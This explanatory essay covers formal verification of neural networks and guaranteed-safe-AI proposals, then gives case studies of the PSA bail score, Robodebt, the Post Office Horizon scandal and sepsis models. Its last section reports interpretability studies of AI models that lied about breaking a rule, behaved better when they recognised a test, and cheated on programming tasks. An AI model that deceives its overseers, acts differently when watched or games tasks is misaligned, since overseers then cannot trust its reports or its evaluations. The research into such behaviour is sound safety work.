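The researchers studied the weights and found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 19, 20, 7, a network puts about 77% of its attention on the 20 and nearly all the rest on the 19, so it outputs 20. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

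The first shortcut works because the attention part of the output is a weighted average. If a network correctly answers 20 for (5, 5, 20, 7), (19, 19, 20, 7) and a few similar sequences, it must also answer 20 for (5, 19, 20, 7), because a mixture of 5s and 19s can't outweigh the 20 if neither number can do so alone. The proof therefore only has to examine sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism, such as the fact that the attention a number gets hardly depends on which number comes last.

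| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use most of the known mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the unexplained part | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to count a sequence as wrong whenever it can't show that the network gets it right.

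Most of the loss comes from what the explanation leaves out. The main pattern in the attention weights, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the remainder is not zero. If a proof leaves out the details of the remainder, its guarantee has to hold even if the remainder does as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantees tended to be better for networks in which the main pattern was more dominant, so the size of the guarantee also measures how complete an explanation is.

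Unexplained remainders become much more damaging when they combine. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in size. But without knowing how they are related, we can prove only that the total is at most 100 in size. In a network with many layers, errors can also multiply from one layer to the next. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst case they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

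One response is to estimate the typical case by assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is evidence otherwise. The estimates would be more realistic, but they would no longer be proofs, and the assumption would fail in the most worrying case, where a hidden mechanism makes the errors add up.

The guarantee of 95.3% is also less useful than it may seem. A tester who tried 10,000 random sequences and found eight errors could say with 95% confidence that the network was right more than 99.8% of the time. Ordinary testing is good enough for measuring average accuracy on a known mix of inputs. Proof is more valuable when a single failure would be disastrous or when an attacker chooses the inputs. Those cases require a guarantee for every input, and people can't tell from a guarantee of average accuracy which inputs are safe.

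### Larger networks

The same kind of proof works for longer sequences. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The proof guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy and took under two minutes to compute. But these networks had only one layer and a very simple task.

In one of two follow-ups listed in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Wilson Wu and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable guarantee for a large language model. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can scale, and think this depends largely on whether researchers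 can understand large networks well enough.

Other methods prove properties directly from a network's weights, without an explanation of what the weights do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons. For image classifiers, researchers more often prove that no small change to a given picture will alter its label. Such a proof is useful against tampering, but it doesn't establish that the original label is correct.

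Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a particular model with 400 billion parameters produced a particular reply. A hospital could use this to check that its supplier had not secretly substituted a cheaper model. But the proof does not show whether the reply is safe to follow.

### Guaranteed safe AI

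In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending verification from programs to their effects on the world. Developers would write a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to produce a proof that anyone could check, showing that the system meets the specification or at least that the probability of harm is below some limit.

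Suppose a neural network controls a pump that gives a patient a sedative. The world model is that the body clears 20% of the drug every hour, so

level in an hour = 0.8 × level now + dose

The specification requires that the level never exceed 10. A small program between the network and the pump blocks any dose that would take the next level above 10. If the level starts at 10 or less, every permitted dose keeps it there, and a dose of zero is always permitted. The level therefore never exceeds 10, whatever dose the network requests. This proof relies on the known mechanism of the small program and the assumed mechanism of the body, so it does not require understanding the network.

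The main objection is that both the specification and the world model may be wrong. A pump that never gives any sedative meets this specification. If a patient with liver disease clears only 5% an hour, the program will calculate a level of 10 and go on allowing a dose of 2, while the true level rises to 22 after ten hours and eventually approaches 40. The patient may die even though the proof contains no mistake. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that most of the dangers people hope to rule out involve bodies, societies and other things that nobody can model precisely enough, and that better AI would not remove this limit.

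Even for ordinary software, it can be hard to say what a program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to argue informally that each program was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule the program had to obey, and eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped to verify seL4, warn that letting AI write the specifications too can create a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

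Defenders of the proposal can reply that testing also depends on assumptions about the world, which usually go unstated. A hospital that tests the pump on 1,000 patients assumes that the next patient will resemble them. Writing down an assumption such as "the body clears 20% of the drug an hour" lets a liver specialist object before anyone is hurt.

Dalrymple and colleagues also don't require a single exact world model. The pump's designers could prove that the level stays below 10 for any clearance rate of 5% or more, and use blood tests to detect a patient who falls outside that range. But the pump could then give a steady dose of at most 0.5 an hour, which would keep the level in a patient with normal clearance at about 2.5, perhaps too low for the drug to work.

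The reply is convincing for a drug pump, because doctors can measure the level of a drug and agree on what level is dangerous. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant that talks to patients, because nobody can yet formally define what counts as misleading someone. But if the assistant writes a program, engineers can specify what the program must do and verify that it does so, without trusting or understanding the assistant.

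## Case studies: transparent and opaque systems in use

A program can work exactly as its designers intended and still serve people badly once a court, a benefits office or a hospital adopts it. Staff may ignore its output, apply it to the wrong cases or hide its mistakes. Good field studies of these problems are rare. The strongest study is about a score that American judges use when deciding bail.

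### A published score in the courtroom

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an explicit-rule system that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court hearing or face a new arrest before trial. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, which supports courts using the score, lists nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and record. Each factor earns points based on how strongly it is related to the outcome. The PSA does not use race or ethnicity, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

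The score for missing a hearing uses four of the nine facts:

| Fact about the arrested person | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of the arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 |

A second table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A man with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one missed hearing last year has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which converts to a score of 4. If he had missed two hearings, he would have 6 points and a score of 5. Similar sums produce his score for a new arrest and decide whether he gets a warning flag for violence. Each area draws up its own table for turning these results into advice for the judge, so two counties may give different advice about the same man even though anyone can check the arithmetic.

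In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues describe their test of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated the PSA for all of them, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen in effect at random. The judge either demanded cash bail or accepted a signature bond, which lets people go without paying a deposit.

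Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. Their counts show how little the judge's decisions changed:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA advice was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision differed from the advice | 30.1% | 24.5% |

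It is harder to measure whether the decisions got better. A judge can make two kinds of mistake: demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or giving a signature bond to someone who then misses a hearing or commits a crime. Only the second kind is eventually discovered, because nobody finds out how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Random assignment lets researchers compare how many times a judge demands bail unnecessarily in two groups, without knowing the number in either. Suppose 750 people in each group of 1,000 would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those 750 in one group and 620 in the other, the judge has demanded bail unnecessarily from 150 people in the first group and 130 in the second. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if 700 or 800 people in each group would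 behave well.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between judges' decisions made with the PSA and those made without it, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. Even the best rule they could find for choosing when to show the judge the PSA would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

They also asked what would have happened if the court had simply followed the PSA's advice. No group in the trial did this, so they could only calculate the best and worst possible results. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the PSA, following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, especially for non-white people. Which system is preferable also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missed hearings, the judge alone was clearly better if unnecessary bail counts as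 at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better even if unnecessary bail counts as only about a third as bad. The PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

This result is compatible with the long record of formulas matching or beating experts. That record rests mostly on how well formulas rank people, whereas this result also depended on the threshold. Dane County's table recommended bail for over a third of people, while the judge demanded it from a quarter. A more lenient table might have removed much of the PSA's disadvantage without any change to the score. The judge may also have known relevant facts that the score leaves out. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a second randomised trial, in Utah, to assess and improve the PSA, takes account of the written statements giving the grounds for each arrest.

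The trial did not compare the PSA with an opaque score, so it can't be used to measure how much the PSA's readability helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it for a decision. It also would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes a way to search for scoring rules that are just as easy to read as the current ones and very likely to improve on them. One practical advantage of a readable score is that a court could compare the old and new points line by line before adopting the new rules.

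### Judges with other aims

Judges in Virginia had a similar points scale for deciding whether some people convicted of non-violent crimes could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how sentences changed after the state introduced it. Judges gave longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no solid evidence that reoffending fell. The version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable reduction in imprisonment.

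This was partly because judges consistently departed from the score when sentencing young defendants. Youth added points because young people reoffend more often, but judges continued to give young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. Many judges think a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, and a judge who thinks so may accept that the score is accurate and still refuse to follow it.

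This makes appropriate reliance harder to define than in experiments about apartment prices. A judge who is lenient with a high-risk 19-year-old has overruled good advice if the only aim is to prevent crime, but may be right if the sentence should also reflect blame. A readable score at least shows people how many points come from age, so they can argue about whether a court should use them. A judge who saw only the total could not tell how much of it came from the defendant's youth.

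### What a single case can tell us

Governments and courts rarely run trials like the one in Dane County, and most of what we know about systems in use comes from inquiries into failures. An inquiry can prove that a kind of failure is possible and, by tracing decisions and documents, can often show why it happened. It can't show how common such failures are, because systems that worked aren't investigated.

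Counting scandals is therefore a poor way to compare transparent and opaque systems. Suppose inquiries have found ten disasters involving explicit rules and two involving neural networks. If governments run 10,000 rule-based systems and 500 neural networks, the disaster rates are 0.1% and 0.4%, so the neural networks are more dangerous despite having fewer scandals. Faults in opaque systems may also be more likely to go unnoticed. The two failures below show how a readable mechanism can fail to protect people, but not how often this happens.

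### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. Recipients reported their earnings every two weeks because each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only a figure for a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

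A simplified example shows what this did. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar they earn above that. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports earning nothing and receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

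Her annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The rule therefore treats her as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she was unemployed. On that income, she would have lost 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 of her benefit in each of those fortnights. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income never changes, but people on unemployment benefit tend to have unsteady incomes. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earns $200 every other fortnight and nothing in between averages $100 a fortnight, so the rule produces no debt even if the person reported no earnings.

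Anyone who knew the rule could have worked out such an example in a few minutes. The officials who designed the scheme knew it, and so did the government lawyers who advised in 2014 that using averages in this way would probably be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. The government went ahead without changing the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the ruling, and the scheme continued. The people who received the demands were often the last to learn of the rule, because the letters did not clearly explain it. They had to find old payslips to show that they owed nothing, and many paid instead.

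The averaging stopped in late 2019, when the government conceded a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. By then, the scheme had raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against over 400,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

A test on a few hundred old cases would have revealed the fault before the scheme began. The department had payslips for many people it had already investigated, so it could have compared the averages with what they actually earned each fortnight. The larger problem was that some people inside the government understood the fault but did not stop the scheme, and the people with good reason to stop it could not see the rule. If the department had published the formula at the start, with a worked example like the one above, benefit recipients and their lawyers could have challenged it years earlier.

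### Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by the computer company Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran the branches soon reported shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office treated many of these as theft or false accounting. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives.

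Horizon was conventional software, so people had written every rule it followed, and its faults were ordinary software bugs. In one that became known in 2015, the screen seemed to freeze while a subpostmaster was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each further press of the "enter" key recorded the delivery again. The accounts showed four deliveries, or £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

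Fujitsu's engineers could read Horizon's code and kept records of known errors, but subpostmasters could see neither the code nor the records. In 2010, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a fault that had affected about 40 branches, and the meeting notes included a warning that it might affect court cases in which people disputed Horizon's figures. A Post Office lawyer received the notes shortly before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster accused of stealing over £70,000. The defence did not receive them, and the court sent Misra, who was pregnant, to prison.

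The law made it difficult for people like Misra to defend themselves. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for this evidence as low, and once a defendant has met it, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable. But Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* points out that subpostmasters could not observe the bugs or obtain evidence of them, so in practice the presumption was usually impossible to overturn.

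The presumption also rests on how often the software works, when a court needs to know how often a reported shortfall is real. Suppose that in a given year, 50 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal from their branches, and software errors create false shortfalls in another 50. The software has worked properly in 99.5% of branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. If the Post Office prosecutes everyone with a shortfall, half of the defendants will be innocent. A good general record is therefore weak evidence about the unusual cases that reach a court. Those cases depend on how common software errors are compared with theft, which a court can't estimate without seeing the error records.

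These records eventually exposed Horizon's faults. More than 500 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, brought a group action against the Post Office, and experts for both sides studied thousands of Fujitsu's fault reports. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. An independent expert would have needed the same documents, and the transaction data for her branch, to help Misra nine years earlier. The source code alone would have helped less, because errors in a large program are hard to find if you don't know where to look.

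Horizon was transparent to its engineers in roughly the sense that Filan had in mind for neural networks. This transparency could have given Fujitsu good reasons to trust or distrust the system, but the courts never heard those reasons. Judges and juries relied instead on the word of an organisation that wanted to win its cases.

### The rule on computer evidence today

The presumption is fairly recent. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer's records in court only if they showed that it had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing that requirement. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) set out this history and asked for views on whether the presumption should change. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software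 generates, such as accounts and automated fraud alerts, and leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that computer records appear in a huge number of prosecutions, including routine driving cases, and the courts would slow down badly if prosecutors had to prove that every computer worked. A narrower rule could avoid much of this delay. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall, proposed that anyone who relies on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, security audits and record of changes. A well-run organisation should already have these documents, and full proof of reliability would be necessary only if they raised doubts.

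The government has not yet abolished the presumption. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the department would work towards a change, according to Westminster Brief's *Post Office Capture Horizon Scandals*. A month later, peers discussed a plan to act through the rules of court procedure instead of a new law, and one objected that this would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Beeban Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. In May the agenda of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with the conditions that the law already sets for some computer evidence. Such rules could prompt more questions in court, but a defendant would still face the presumption that the computer was right.

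A 2024 report found that Capture, a simpler program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, was probably faulty too. The first appeal against a Capture conviction has reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 victims of the Horizon scandal, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In October the government announced an independent investigation into pre-Horizon software.

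### A sepsis warning without explanations

Hospital staff sometimes trust systems whose workings they cannot inspect. *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020), by Mark Sendak and colleagues, describes the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and early treatment helps. A neural network used patients' records to estimate who in the emergency department was developing it. Specialist nurses monitored the estimates and telephoned the doctor in charge of any patient who seemed at risk. The doctor then decided what to do.

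The system did not explain its estimates, and the developers thought explanations would have done little to earn trust. Instead, they worked with nurses and doctors from the beginning, tested the network on the hospital's past patients, and ran it silently on current ones before anyone acted on its output. They also left the diagnosis to the doctor and kept asking staff about problems. A nurse who doubted an alert could look at the patient's chart or talk to the doctor, so a mistaken estimate did not lead directly to treatment.

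This is good evidence that staff can come to trust an unexplained system enough to use it. It is much weaker evidence that their trust was well placed, partly because Sendak and his colleagues built the system themselves, and partly because their account does not measure how often staff followed correct alerts and rejected wrong ones. But the reasons the team gave staff for trusting the system were mostly sound. Local tests and a silent trial provide a track record on the kind of patient the system is meant for, which a heat map or a list of important factors would not.

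A sepsis model from the company Epic shows what can happen without such tests. Hundreds of American hospitals had used it when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

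Epic's model converted a weighted sum into a probability, so it was far simpler than Duke's neural network. People could in principle have read it, but Epic treated the details as proprietary, which made the model a black box to the hospitals. It also performed badly. Staff at Duke had better reasons to trust their neural network, even though nobody could read it. With only two hospitals and two models, we can't conclude that opaque models are generally safer, but the comparison does show that a hospital should ask for local test results even when a supplier's model is simple.

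### Anthropic's investigations of its own models

Anthropic can look inside its models in a way that defendants in the Post Office cases never could with Horizon. It says that its tools for describing a model's internal workings in plain language make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. In 2026 its researchers used these tools on several models that had behaved in unwanted ways. The descriptions mainly helped them identify possible causes, find information that the models' written answers left out, and choose something to change in an experiment.

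Interpretability tools helped researchers trace Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. They also suggested a motive for Claude Mythos Preview's false denial that it had broken a rule, but the researchers had no record to check this explanation against.

An experiment can provide a stronger check. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes an earlier investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as influential. The model behaved very well in safety tests but often remarked that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour became somewhat more common. They compared this with the effect of altering random patterns, to check that they had not merely disturbed the model. The result suggests that recognising the tests accounted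 for some of the good behaviour, though it can't show exactly how the model would behave outside them.

Anthropic's 2026 study *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* used a similar method to investigate why the same model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The researchers had the model write stories about characters with various emotions and recorded its activity for each emotion. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed at a task it could not complete honestly. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often, and when they strengthened the pattern for calm, it cheated less. They concluded that the desperation pattern affects the model's behavior, a claim that other experiments could refute. They did not conclude that the model feels desperate.

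This finding could be useful in practice because the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning seemed composed. A monitor that measured the pattern might have given a warning that the text did not. But the researchers chose which incidents to investigate and which results to publish, so we can't tell from these successes how often inspection finds the real cause of a fault. Outsiders can't easily find out either, because they would need access to the models' activations, which Anthropic controls, much as the subpostmasters needed the error records that Fujitsu held.
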